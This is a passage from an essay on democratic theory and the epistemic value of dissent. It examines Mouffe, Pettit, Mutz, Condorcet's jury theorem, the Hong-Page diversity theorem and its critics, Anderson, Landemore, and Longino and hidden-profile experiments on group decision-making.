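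Reason has an unusually small role in this argument. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, Mouffe argues that people must already agree in many everyday judgements before any procedure can work among them. They become attached to democracy through shared practices and strong feelings, with little help from arguments about its rationality. She warns that where politicians offer no real choice, some citizens lose interest and others turn to religious, ethnic or moral identities that democratic politics can't contain. She mentions the advance of extreme right-wing parties in Europe, but does not test whether too much consensus caused it.

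In *Agonistic Critiques of Liberalism*, the political philosopher Thomas Fossen (2008) argues that Mouffe's conclusion doesn't follow from her premises. If power lies behind every consensus, good or bad, its presence is no reason to oppose any of them. Fossen adds that appealing to the value of pluralism would be circular, because Mouffe seems to value pluralism for making political contest possible. He concludes that she needs a further commitment to emancipation, meaning a permanent effort to expose and redress the harms that exclusion causes.

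Once Mouffe accepts that commitment, her argument needs a premise about knowledge. People can't redress a harm until they know about it, and contestation lets those who suffer it say where the shoe pinches, in Dewey's image. Her case for challenging every consensus therefore depends on dissenters revealing something that the consensus conceals, whereas her case for treating opponents as adversaries concerns peace and doesn't require anyone to learn anything.

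### Knops's objection and an agonist's reply

The political theorist Andrew Knops argued in *Agonism as Deliberation* (2007) that Mouffe presupposes the reasoned agreement she rejects. In *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation* (2012), he restated the objection as a charge of performative contradiction, meaning that the act of making her claim conflicts with what she claims. According to Knops, Mouffe denies that a universal rational consensus is possible, but she makes this denial as a universal claim and gives reasons why everyone should accept it. Her model of democracy also assumes that adversaries agree on basic principles and can recognise oppression.

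Gürsözlü defended agonism in a 2009 reply. According to Knops, Gürsözlü argued that Mouffe never claimed to stand outside the struggle for power, and that her version of democracy is itself a hegemonic project. It openly excludes those who want to destroy democratic institutions, and people inside it can share values without claiming that reason compels everyone to adopt them. Gürsözlü added that absorbing agonism into deliberative theory would also be an attempt at domination.

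Knops answered that this may explain the shared values but doesn't address the universal claim. He also argued that if some agreements are less partial than others, a least partial agreement must be conceivable, and it would be a universal consensus. The second argument doesn't work, because some positive fractions are smaller than others and yet there is no smallest one. Similarly, agreements might exclude fewer and fewer interests without any excluding none.

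The charge of contradiction is also weaker than Knops believes. People can offer reasons to everyone while expecting that some won't be persuaded. Mouffe quotes Wittgenstein's answer to whether he would give reasons to a man whose principles he opposed: "Certainly; but how far do they go?"

Knops does better when he asks how anyone could know that a consensus is hegemonic. Mouffe and her co-author Ernesto Laclau had defined hegemony as a particular view that passes for a universal one. To show that this has happened, critics must compare the view with whatever it leaves out. Knops thinks they might do so by acting on their expectations of others, getting an unexpected reaction, and working out what they had misunderstood. For example, officials might think everybody is happy to claim benefits online, until claimants without internet access protest outside the office. The officials then know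 that their "everybody" left some people out. Knops concludes that agonism describes one stage of a longer deliberation towards more inclusive agreement. Someone who doubts that the goal of this process is universal agreement can still accept that the officials have learned something.

### Whether politics is essentially a contest

Many recent theorists go beyond Mouffe's case for contest and treat contest as the essence of politics. In *How Not to Be a Realist*, the political theorist Colin Bird (2025) objects that they seldom argue for this view. He mainly criticizes "realists", who think political theory should start from politics as it is rather than from moral ideals. One of them, Matt Sleat, defines politics as "the sphere of contest between human wills" competing to determine a decision.

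Bird calls the mistake "contest-fetishism", after Karl Marx's commodity-fetishism. Marx accused the economists of his time of mistaking the workings of capitalism for laws of nature. Bird suspects that theorists who grew up with party elections, adversarial courts and combative news media similarly mistake a local habit for a permanent feature of politics. He doubts that the idea of politics as contest fits medieval monasteries, for example, or the Ottoman millet system, under which religious communities ran many of their own affairs.

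Realists could reply that by "contest" they mean only that politics involves conflict. Bird answers that this is true but uninformative, because Rawls and Habermas never denied it, and that "contest" normally means more than conflict. Scientists who interpret quantum mechanics differently are having a dispute, while two laboratories racing to produce a vaccine are in a contest, because one of them can win. People in a contest want above all not to lose, so they avoid admitting mistakes.

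A fair contest also has to let people take part without first judging the merits of their case. Bird thinks this leads people to treat the mere fact that somebody contests a view as a sign that both sides have a point, which benefits anyone with a bad argument. He contrasts this with Mill's view that a reasoned objection obliges people to reconsider their opinion. Agonists ask people to admit that their opinion is contestable, but then let them carry on as before.

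The charge of offering no argument applies better to passing definitions like Sleat's than to Mouffe, who argues from the way groups form their identities. Even so, she moves quickly from the claim that groups need a contrast to the claim that they need opponents. Bird's own evidence is limited. He notes that the word "contestation" came into wide use only recently, but people may have practised contestation long before they had a word for it. He also finds it implausible that political polarisation and the academic fashion for contest are unconnected, but he cites no research that connects them. In *Agonism, Democracy, and the Moral Equality of Voice*, White (2022) confirms that agonism "has now become the norm" in political theory. He finds the version associated with Mouffe fundamentally flawed, but distinguishes it from a "tempered" version. Bird's criticism leaves room for a defence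 that explains how contestation benefits people.

### Pettit on contestability and domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers a defence of this kind. He defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her choices, even if he never uses it. The slave of a kind master is still unfree, because she depends on his staying kind.

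Governments interfere with everyone, through taxes and criminal law for example. Pettit holds that they avoid dominating people only if something forces them to take account of those people's interests and opinions. Consent can't provide this protection, because nobody could get everyone to consent to every law, and a general consent to the whole system would permit almost anything. Pettit proposes instead that people should be able to contest whatever the government decides. To do so, they need to know its reasons, have a way to object, such as a court or an ombudsman, and get a proper hearing from a body that can change the decision. He thinks public debate is often the wrong place for this hearing, because a heated majority might not listen to an unpopular minority.

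Pettit also describes contestation as a way to detect error. In *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), he compares citizens to authors and editors of their laws. As authors, they use elections to push politicians to look for policies that serve common interests. As editors, they contest policies that supposedly serve common interests but do not. In his terms, elections reduce false negatives (good policies the government has overlooked), and contestation reduces false positives (bad policies it has adopted).

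Contestation can protect people only if it detects such errors reasonably well. Suppose a health ministry closes a maternity ward and local women appeal. If the appeal board can't tell a well-founded complaint from a baseless one, it will decide more or less at random, and the women will have exchanged one arbitrary power for another. But accuracy alone is not enough for Pettit, because he sees detecting errors as part of how contestation serves its purpose of protecting people from domination. Even if an exceptionally wise minister found and corrected all her mistakes without hearing from anyone, the women would still depend on her goodwill.

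The connection with error also helps with a difficulty that Estlund and Landemore raise for theories that base democracy on equal status, including, in their view, Pettit's later work. They ask why an equal say should matter so much if it leads to unjust decisions that a more accurate procedure would have avoided. If people can contest injustices successfully, the conflict between equal status and good decisions is less severe, though it remains.

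### What Mutz found about hearing the other side

Deliberative democrats and agonists both make claims about how encountering opponents affects citizens. The American political scientist Diana Mutz tested some of these claims in two 2002 articles and in her book *Hearing the Other Side* (2006).

*Cross-cutting Social Networks* (2002) used a national telephone survey of just under 800 Americans, conducted around the 1996 presidential election. Respondents named the people they discussed politics with and said how much they agreed with each one. Interviewers asked them to give reasons for their own political views and reasons why other people might hold opposing views. To measure tolerance, interviewers asked whether respondents would allow the group they most disliked to exercise civil liberties, such as holding a public rally.

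People who heard more disagreement could give more reasons for the views they opposed, but not noticeably more for their own. Mill expected challenges to teach people the grounds of their own beliefs as well, so this result supports only half of what he expected. It is not a complete test of his claim, because people may understand their reasons better without being able to list more of them.

The effect on tolerance was less direct. Respondents who knew more of the other side's reasons were more tolerant, and so were those with close personal ties to people they disagreed with. A single survey can't show what caused this, since tolerant people may be more willing to make such friends. Mutz therefore ran a laboratory experiment that randomly assigned about 80 students to read arguments for or against their own opinions. Reading opposing arguments increased tolerance among students who were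 good at seeing another person's point of view, but not among the others. With so few students, a difference between subgroups is only weak evidence. Still, the experiment suggests that people can learn what their opponents think without becoming more willing to protect those opponents' rights.

In *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* (2002), Mutz combined the 1996 survey with another from the 1992 election. People who heard more disagreement took longer to decide how to vote, were less likely to vote, and took less part in campaigns. She found two explanations. Some people became ambivalent after hearing both sides, while others stayed out of politics to avoid offending friends or relatives, especially if they disliked conflict. She concluded in her book that the social surroundings that help people deliberate are poor at encouraging them to participate.

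Mutz's findings create a problem for Mouffe, who expected confrontation to keep citizens engaged and consensus to make them apathetic. They don't refute her, because she was writing about the choice between political parties, while Mutz was writing about conversations between acquaintances. A sharp contrast between parties could still motivate people to vote even if they talk only to their own side. But these voters would rarely meet the adversaries Mouffe wants them to respect, and would have to learn that respect some other way.

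### If disagreement taught nobody anything

Rawls's argument would hold even if listening to an opponent never revealed a mistake, a new fact or an unfamiliar reason, and so would Mouffe's case for turning enemies into adversaries. People who will never persuade each other still have good reason to compete through elections rather than by force. But Mouffe's case for challenging every consensus would be much weaker in that case.

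The deliberative democrats could still defend an equal vote and an equal turn to speak, but the turn to speak would become a formality, and it would be hard to explain why anyone should feel respected by it. Of the two sources of tolerance in Mutz's survey, knowledge of the other side's reasons would disappear, though close ties with opponents might remain. People might vote a little more, since opposing arguments would no longer make them ambivalent.

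Pettit's argument would lose the most. The women who lost their maternity ward could still delay the closure by filing appeals, and the fear of delay might make the ministry more cautious. But neither the ministry nor the appeal board could learn from those appeals that the ministry had made a mistake. The power to obstruct gives its holders some protection, but they can also use it against people with a better claim, such as patients in another town who need the money the closure would save.

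## The return to knowledge in democratic theory after 2000

Pettit's appeals protect people only if the appeals can reveal mistakes, and many theorists have come to think that the value of democracy as a whole similarly depends partly on how good its decisions are. David Estlund argued for this in a 1997 article by imagining a government that settles disputes by tossing a coin. The coin favours nobody, so people who valued only fairness would have no reason to object to it. Most people would object, because they expect elections and debates to produce better policies than chance would.

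Theorists who return to questions of knowledge also want to answer the case for epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. Its supporters complain that ignorant voters choose bad policies, which harm everyone else. The principle that each citizen deserves an equal say doesn't answer this complaint. So epistemic democrats, who justify democracy at least partly by its tendency to reach good decisions, try to show that the many can decide as well as the knowledgeable few, or better.

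In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compared three models of how democracies might use what their citizens know. Two are theorems, one about majority votes and the other about diverse teams, and the third is Dewey's account of democracy as shared experiment. She judged them by how well they explain three features of democracy: citizens know different things, they discuss as well as vote, and they get feedback on their decisions through elections and protests. The models also differ greatly in how much use they make of disagreement.

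### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance of choosing correctly, and that chance is better than half. They all vote for the option they think is correct, and they err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

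For example, take three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 0.648. With 11 such voters it rises to 0.753, and with 101 voters to about 0.979. The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is more often wrong than right. If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of a 101-voter group is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

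A large group quickly loses its advantage over a single voter when its members copy others. Suppose 51 of the 101 voters copy the same newspaper columnist, who is also right 60 per cent of the time. The columnist then decides every vote, and 101 people do no better than one. If the voters divide almost equally among three columnists, they do only as well as three voters. Even if only 21 people copy one columnist and the other 80 judge for themselves, the majority's accuracy falls from 0.979 to about 0.71. The 21 always vote the same way, and when they are wrong, the other 80 usually don't cast the 51 correct votes needed for a majority.

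*When diversity in voting trumps ability* (2025) calls the theorem's assumptions "fairly restrictive". Independence is especially hard to achieve in a democracy because citizens read the same news, join parties and persuade one another. Discussion may make each of them more accurate, but may also lead them to make the same mistakes, and the theorem can't show which effect will be larger.

Condorcet's model has no role for dissenters beyond casting their votes. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, about 40 will typically be wrong, and the group succeeds by outvoting them, without needing to hear their reasons. The group also does not need members who think differently from one another, if their errors are independent.

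People can still use the size of the minority to judge how confident to be in the result. If both options seemed equally likely to be right before the vote, a result of 61 to 40 makes the odds about 5,000 to 1 that the majority is right. With a result of 51 to 50, the chance is only 60 per cent, the same as for a single voter. People who learn only which side won can't tell these cases apart. But dissent is useful here only as a count of votes, since Condorcet's voters never change one another's minds or check later whether they chose well.

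### The claim that diversity trumps ability

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a team chosen at random can outperform a team of the best individual performers. Differences between people are essential in their model because the best performers tend to be alike and therefore get stuck in the same places.

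In Hong and Page's model, solvers look for the best of a fixed set of solutions. Each starts with a solution and improves on it as far as they can. When one gets stuck, another takes over, and the team stops when no member can improve on the solution further. For the theorem to hold, all solvers must rank the solutions the same way, with no ties, and never replace a solution with a worse one. Each solver must sometimes fail when working alone. For every solution except the best, someone in the pool must be able to improve on it. One solver must also have a higher average score than all the others.

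A small example, adapted from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023), satisfies these conditions. A town has four possible flood plans, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, and three planners who try to improve whichever plan they receive.

| Starting plan | Value | Ana ends at | Ben ends at | Carla ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | B | A | B |
| B | 50 | B | C | B |
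| C | 75 | D | C | C |
| D | 100 | D | D | D |

If each starting plan is equally likely, Ana averages 75 points, while Ben and Carla average 68.75 each. Ana is the best planner, but she can't improve plan B, and a second Ana would get stuck there too. Ana and Ben together always reach plan D. Starting from A, for example, Ana moves to B, Ben moves to C, and Ana finishes at D.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof with a die in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Each face stands for one of six solvers, and there are unlimited copies of each. A random team chosen by 50 throws will almost certainly include all six solvers. Among the solvers chosen by 10,000 throws, the 50 best performers will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver. With all six solvers, the random team always finds the best solution, because at least one member can improve on any other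 solution. The copies sometimes fail, because they all get stuck where the original does. The probability of this result approaches 1 as the number of throws grows.

Thompson objects that the theorem was false as published, because Hong and Page had not ruled out ties in value. She thinks the corrected version does little more than restate its assumptions, since a group that always succeeds must outperform one that sometimes fails. She also denies that the theorem applies to people, because ten human painters would divide the work of painting a house, while ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times.

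Romaniega adds that Hong and Page misdescribed their theorem. They asked readers to imagine an organisation choosing between the 20 applicants with the best test scores and 20 picked at random, but the theorem compares copies of the single best applicant with a group large enough to include everyone needed to beat her. Romaniega also changes some of the assumptions to show how much the result depends on them, and proves an opposite theorem, in which ability trumps diversity. In this version, solvers can block each other's suggestions, and members of the diverse group are slightly less able. He does not claim that his theorem describes society either.

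One of Romaniega's criticisms goes too far. He says that in his example a team can't outperform the best solver without including her. This is true if success means reaching the best plan, but the theorem measures it by average value. Ben and Carla together turn plans A and B into C, so they average 81.25 points, more than Ana or any number of copies of her. They also do better than Ana and Carla, who still average 75 because the only plan Carla can improve is one that Ana can also improve. A team therefore benefits from members who can make progress where the others are stuck, and individual scores aren't enough to identify those members. This supports diversity, but it doesn't show that choosing members at random will find the right people.

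### The simulation and the replies to Thompson

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which gives a fairer comparison than the theorem because it uses 10 different top performers. In the simulation, 2,000 points are arranged in a circle, each with a value. Every solver has three step lengths between 1 and 20 and tries them in a fixed order, moving ahead whenever a step leads to a higher value. Of the 6,840 possible solvers, a team of 10 chosen at random did better than a team of the 10 best.

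Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness, which is known to improve many algorithms. Hong and Page had measured the difference between two solvers by comparing their step lengths position by position. Teams that Thompson assembled to have the highest possible diversity on this measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls her mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but her discussion of randomness valuable. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Singer defends the original explanation and argues that the dispute shows a need for clearer measures of diversity.

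Thompson's published data support Singer on this point. Her 10 best solvers included one with the steps 17, 10 and 6 and another with the steps 10, 6 and 17. The place-by-place measure counts them as completely different, yet they repeat the same steps in the same order and differ only in where they begin. Together, her 10 best solvers used only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths, while her random team used 19. This was a single run, but it suggests that the random team did search in more varied ways, and that Thompson's "maximally diverse" teams may not have.

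The simulation's relevance to experts is less clear. Holman, Berger and colleagues argue in *Diversity and Democracy* (2018) that its best performers should not count as experts. Because the value of each point is random, good results in one part of the circle are a poor guide to what will work elsewhere. In a related model with more plausible experts, they find that diversity no longer trumps ability, but it does again if other features change, such as how the group deliberates. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* also finds that random groups tend to be more varied than expert groups only under certain conditions, including a sufficiently irregular problem and many available ways of searching. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's work and concludes that diversity may sometimes trump ability but that these models can't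 reliably show when.

Results with people are also mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which diversity beat ability when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when they worked on an abstract statistical problem. The safest reading of Hong and Page is therefore the modest one by the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson, who takes them to have shown that "choose the best individuals" doesn't hold by definition for every team. A coach picking a relay team, for example, should still choose the fastest runners.

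Even on this reading, the model has little to do with disagreement. Its solvers differ in how they search, but they rank all solutions alike and accept every improvement, so they always finish in unanimous agreement. By contrast, the nurse and the disabled campaigner who disagree about assisted dying may each think the other's proposed improvement makes things worse. Hong and Page argued for diverse perspectives in the search for solutions, but their argument leaves open what a group gains when its members disagree about which solution is better.

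### What dissent does before, at and after a decision

Anderson thinks Dewey's model fits democracy better than either theorem. In his model, citizens use democratic institutions to pool information scattered among people with different experiences, and then learn from the results of the policies they choose. She puts more weight on open dissent than Dewey did, and gives it a role at each stage of a decision.

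Before a decision, dissenters bring up problems and alternatives that other people have missed. Suppose a council plans to move a clinic from the town centre to a cheaper building beside a motorway. Patients without cars can explain that they won't be able to reach it. Perhaps someone will suggest a bus, or a smaller clinic in the old building. If those patients stay silent, the council will compare costs without knowing that they would lose access to the clinic.

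Majority voting allows the council to act while some members still disagree. Anderson prefers this to requiring consensus, which pressures the last few objectors to give way and conceal their doubts. A vote of nine to four leaves a public record that four councillors expected the move to fail. Condorcet would treat them as probably mistaken, but Anderson also sees them as people who will watch for signs that the majority was wrong.

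After the decision, critics help everyone find out how it has worked. The four councillors can ask for attendance figures, patients can protest, and journalists can report on missed appointments. The next election gives the majority a reason to respond. This continued dissent matters because people committed to a policy are often slow to notice its failures. Dissent can therefore be useful even if the majority made a reasonable choice with the information it had.

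Neither theorem includes this last stage. Condorcet's voters make one choice, and Hong and Page's solvers recognise a better solution as soon as they see it. Dewey saw that people often have to live with a policy before they can judge it.

### The forestry groups

Anderson illustrates her argument with community forestry groups in India and Nepal, drawing on research by the economist Bina Agarwal. Governments gave these village groups responsibility for protecting and managing local forests. Women made up less than 10 per cent of the members, although they gathered most of the firewood. When groups closed forests to let the trees recover, some women's trips for firewood lengthened from one or two hours to four or five.

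Excluding women damaged each stage of the groups' decisions. Few women were present to say how much fuel their households needed, or how much people could gather without harming the trees. Women also had little say over the rules, and no effective way to get them changed when they caused hardship. Even if the forests recovered, the groups were ill-equipped to find rules that would protect the trees and also let families cook.

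The case supports Anderson's claim that excluding people deprives a group of what those people know. But ignorance may not fully explain the harm. Men whose wives now spent several more hours fetching wood probably noticed. If they knew and kept the rules anyway, the main problem was that they lacked a reason to care. Anderson's model partly allows for this, because it includes accountability as well as discussion. Votes and protests can force officials to act on a complaint they would rather ignore. The women needed both a hearing and the power to force a response, but one example can't show how much of the harm each would have prevented.

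Anderson argues for including the women on grounds of knowledge, but she also appeals to citizens' autonomy, their claim to decide for themselves which problems they should deal with together, and to the fairness of including everyone a decision affects. These reasons would still apply if the men had known exactly which rules were best, because the women would have had shorter trips for firewood but no part in governing a forest they depended on.

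Fair inclusion also affects what counts as success in Anderson's model. A policy that solves a problem for men by creating one for women doesn't count as a success for the public. Anderson therefore needs a moral judgement about whose problems count before she can say how well a group has used its knowledge, much as Dewey needed his democratic ideal. Her argument isn't circular, because once people agree that the women's burdens count, whether including women leads to better rules is a factual question.

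### Landemore's way past Rawls

Rawls's theory starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about justice and the good life, so his followers could object that no one is in a position to say which decisions are better. The political theorist Hélène Landemore took up this objection in a 2017 article about what she and others call the "epistemic turn" in democratic theory. She argued that such disagreement had wrongly discouraged theorists from claiming that democratic procedures tend to find the truth, and that Joshua Cohen and Estlund had shown how to make this claim within Rawls's own framework.

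Cohen did so by separating the idea of truth from philosophical theories about it. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether a belief is true because it corresponds to reality or because it coheres with other beliefs. But both sides can accept that "slavery is unjust" is true only if slavery is unjust. Citizens can use this everyday idea to argue that a policy is mistaken without asking anyone to accept a controversial philosophy. In Cohen's view, Rawls was right to keep such philosophies out of the justification of laws but did not need to exclude truth itself.

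Estlund argued that political liberalism must claim that at least its principle of acceptable justification is true. He also argued that a democratic decision, like a jury's verdict, can have authority even if it is wrong, but only if citizens can reasonably accept that the procedure does better than chance. Landemore thinks this makes Estlund's theory more dependent on truth than he admits. If a law's legitimacy depends partly on the procedure finding right answers more often than chance, then truth matters in judging the procedure as well as in the citizens' arguments.

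This argument shows only that democrats may appeal to good results. Landemore relies heavily on Hong and Page to show that democracy produces them. She argues that nobody can predict which problems a country will face over the coming decades, so nobody can know whose way of thinking will be useful. Including everyone on equal terms gives the country the widest range of ideas to draw on. She concludes that randomly selected citizens should replace elected representatives.

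Romaniega attacks this use of the theorem. He quotes Landemore's claim that a random group of people who think differently can be better than "a bunch of Einsteins". But the theorem guarantees this only because it assumes that a group of Einsteins achieves no more than a single Einstein. Benson (2021) instead objects, in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, that political problems are more complex than Landemore and the theorem assume.

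Landemore's point about uncertainty still has some value without the theorem. A country that doesn't know what problems lie ahead has reason not to rely on people who all think alike. The forestry groups might have done better if they had asked from the start who used the forest and how. But this is an argument for keeping a wide range of perspectives available, which an elected parliament might do if it consulted widely. It doesn't show that variety matters more than competence, or that random selection is the best way to get variety. Landemore herself accepts that a procedure can gather people's knowledge without being certain to reach the truth.

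### Democrats who reject the appeal to results

The philosopher Fabienne Peter agrees that democracy has epistemic value but denies that this value depends on reaching an independently correct answer. In *Democratic Legitimacy* (2009), she argues that a decision is legitimate if it results from deliberation among equals that meets standards of fair inquiry. She takes those standards largely from Helen Longino's account of science. Under these standards, people must have places to voice criticism, others must respond to it, and nobody may dismiss a speaker because of their status.

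Peter's view makes it easier to criticise the forestry groups, because she can say at once that a group that ignores the women's objections is conducting a bad inquiry. Landemore has to ask whether including women would produce better rules, which might take years to discover. Peter's view is also useful where people disagree about how to measure success, since they can examine the discussion without first agreeing on the right result.

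Peter still has to explain why such a discussion is good for knowledge and not merely fair. Criticism seems valuable to inquirers because it helps them notice errors or understand their reasons better. If it never did either, people might still owe one another a reply, but it would be odd to say that criticism improved their inquiry. It is therefore hard for Peter to avoid claiming that people learn from deliberation, even if she doesn't claim that it usually finds the right policy.

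Nadia Urbinati, a political theorist, rejects the appeal to knowledge more completely. She values democracy because it gives citizens equal political liberty, including the freedom to make mistakes and change their minds. That liberty lets a defeated minority keep arguing and try to win the next election, so she has a reason to protect dissent whether or not it improves anyone's judgement.

Urbinati and Maria Paula Saffon also think epistemic democrats take a dangerous risk. Their worry, as Vandamme (2019) explains it in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, is that anyone who values democracy only for its decisions should give it up if another system would decide better. The history of Hong and Page's theorem shows why this is more than a theoretical problem. Landemore used the theorem to defend democracy, while Romaniega thinks that, properly applied, it would support a form of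 epistocracy. If democracy were valued only for its decisions, citizens' right to vote could depend on which of them is right about the mathematics.

The worry applies much less to people who value democracy for both epistemic and political reasons. Estlund can still rely on his argument that expertise alone gives nobody authority, and Anderson can still appeal to autonomy and fair inclusion. The worry applies more to Jack Knight and James Johnson, who, on Landemore's reading, suggest that only the practical benefits of political equality can justify it.

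But Urbinati's position also has a weakness. If citizens' freedom to make mistakes were all that mattered, she could not object to a democracy that regularly chose disastrous policies by fair votes. People who have to live with those policies want some assurance that decisions are made with care. Estlund's coin remains a problem for anyone who claims that results don't matter. Urbinati could answer that citizens' opinions play no part in a coin toss, whereas a vote gives each citizen a share in the decision. This explains why citizens should vote, but not why they should inform themselves first.

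### Do political theorists rely on epistemic benefits?

In connecting this literature to AI, Fazelpour and Fleisher write that theorists who emphasise the political value of disagreement "frequently" treat its epistemic benefits as central to their view. They give better reasoning and justification as an example.

Fazelpour and Fleisher cite only Anderson's 2006 paper and Landemore's 2017 article for their claim about what political theorists frequently believe. Both fit the description in part, since each cares about political equality and thinks that disagreement or diversity improves decisions. But both are epistemic democrats defending that position, so citing them doesn't show that political theorists in general frequently share these views. Fazelpour and Fleisher also cite Mouffe and Mutz, but only as examples of work on the political importance of disagreement.

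Landemore's article contains evidence against the claim. She describes the core principle of deliberative democracy as the idea that laws get their legitimacy from public deliberation among free equals. In her view, nobody explicitly stated or properly defended the separate claim that equality also improves decisions until Estlund and other epistemic democrats took it up. She mentions James Fishkin, who studies how deliberation changes public opinion. He worries about bias and polarisation and thinks that people are better informed after deliberating, but he is agnostic about whether they come closer to a correct answer. Landemore does find a hidden epistemic assumption in Habermas's early work, but a theorist can assume that deliberation has a benefit without regarding that benefit as central.

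Fazelpour and Fleisher's description needs separate evidence for the agonists, and Mouffe provides little, since she doubts that reason can settle the most important disputes. Her case for challenging every consensus depends on dissenters revealing something that the consensus conceals, but she leaves this premise out, and critics have had to supply it. Pettit comes closer to fitting the description because he says openly that contestation detects bad policies, though he values this as protection from domination. Rawls and Urbinati don't fit it at all.

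A claim about what theorists frequently believe needs a wider survey than two citations or the handful of theorists considered here. The evidence better supports the claim that some political defences of disagreement, such as Pettit's, work only if people can learn from those who disagree with them, whether or not the theorists say so. Others, such as Rawls's case against a state church, don't need this premise, so each argument has to be checked separately.

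## How dissent helps a group to know more, and when it does not

Since 1990, philosophers and psychologists have described several ways people learn from those who disagree with them. Their evidence ranges from historical cases to experiments with hundreds of groups. Each benefit depends on conditions that many groups don't meet.

### Criticism and hidden assumptions

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Helen Longino explained why scientists need critics even when they observe carefully and reason well. Scientists describe their data in one set of terms and state their hypotheses in another, so they need background assumptions to connect the two. One of her examples is a set of chipped stones from the time of early humans, which fitted two different accounts of human evolution. Researchers who assumed that hunting by men drove human evolution saw the stones as hunting tools, while others,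 who thought that gathering by women had mattered more, saw them as tools for digging up and preparing plants.

If everyone in a field makes the same assumption, they are unlikely to notice it, let alone look for evidence. Someone who doesn't share it may ask why the stones have to be weapons. The others must then support the assumption, weaken their conclusion or admit that they were guessing. Longino argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) that scientists have no other check on such assumptions, because nobody can step outside every point of view to judge between them.

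Objections achieve nothing if nobody has to answer them, so Longino proposed four norms for a scientific community, which Peter later drew on for her account of democracy. The community needs recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members' beliefs must change over time in response to the arguments, though they needn't accept every objection. They also need public standards that critics can appeal to. Finally, every perspective starts with a claim to attention, but people can lose that claim by refusing to engage with criticism. Longino calls this "tempered" equality of intellectual authority.

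Anna Leuschner, a philosopher of science, has argued that the norm of public standards makes Longino's account circular. A community needs good standards before its criticism can be objective, yet on Longino's view criticism makes standards good. The circularity seems harmless if people can question one standard while relying on others. For example, biologists can use statistical methods to criticise a way of dating fossils, and later revise those methods for other reasons. The circularity would be more serious if a whole community had adopted its standards together and no member could imagine different ones.

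That possibility is why Longino wants different perspectives as well as good procedures. Rolin (2021) quotes her claim that diversity of perspectives is "necessary for vigorous and epistemically effective critical discourse". A field can have journals, referees and public standards but no critics who would question what everyone takes for granted. Lougheed (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Deep Disagreements*, describes a possible case. José Duarte and colleagues argued in 2015 that social psychologists are overwhelmingly liberal, build liberal values into their research questions, and avoid topics that might support another political view. Referees with the same politics would probably overlook these biases.

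Longino explains how a critic can reveal an assumption, but her argument and historical cases cannot show how often this happens or how much it improves the results. To find that out, researchers have to compare groups that differ in how much their members disagree.

### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists often make this comparison with a task called a hidden profile. Each group member receives some facts that the others also have and some that the others lack. Each member's facts point to the wrong choice on their own, so the group needs to combine them to find the right one.

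Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used such a task in an experiment published in 2006. Students in groups of three acted as a committee choosing a pilot for an airline. Before the discussion, each student memorised a sheet about four candidates and named a favourite. Candidate C was the best, but this was hard to see from one sheet.

| | Candidate C | Candidates A, B and D, each |
|---|---|---|
| On one member's sheet | 3 good points, 3 bad | 4 good points, 2 bad |
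| On all three sheets together | 7 good points, 3 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |

In preliminary tests, 87 per cent of people who saw all the facts chose C, compared with 11 per cent of those who saw one sheet. The researchers then formed groups according to the members' favourites. In 28 groups, all three members favoured the same wrong candidate, and only two groups (7 per cent) chose C. In 46 groups, the members disagreed but were all wrong, and 12 (26 per cent) chose C. In another 42 groups, the members disagreed and one of them already favoured C, and 26 (62 per cent) chose C.

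All the groups had the same facts between them, so the groups with dissent did not succeed by knowing more at the start. The groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes on average, while those that began in agreement talked for 15. They also mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts instead of 54 per cent, and spent less of the time repeating what everybody knew. In one unanimous group, the members told one another whom they preferred and finished without mentioning any facts. A dissenter can therefore help others find the right answer even if her own is wrong, because the group can no longer settle the matter by comparing preferences.

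The evidence that mistaken dissenters help is weaker than the evidence that a correct one does. If mistaken dissenters made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 7 and 26 per cent would appear by chance about four times in a hundred. The researchers also could not assign students to groups entirely at random, because they needed particular combinations of favourites. Nearly three-quarters of the groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong still failed.

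The conditions favoured discussion as well. The researchers told the students that one candidate was clearly the best and that each of them knew something the others didn't. Real committees seldom know either. Their members may also have different aims, so someone might withhold a fact that would help a rival candidate.

### Outsiders and what they bring

People may exchange facts more carefully when an outsider is present. Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale tested this with members of American fraternities and sororities. Three members of the same fraternity or sorority began working on a problem, and about five minutes later a newcomer joined them, either from their own house or from another. The Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the ‘socially distinct’ outsider* (2009) reports that groups with an outsider were more likely to solve the problem than groups without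 one, but thought they had worked together less well.

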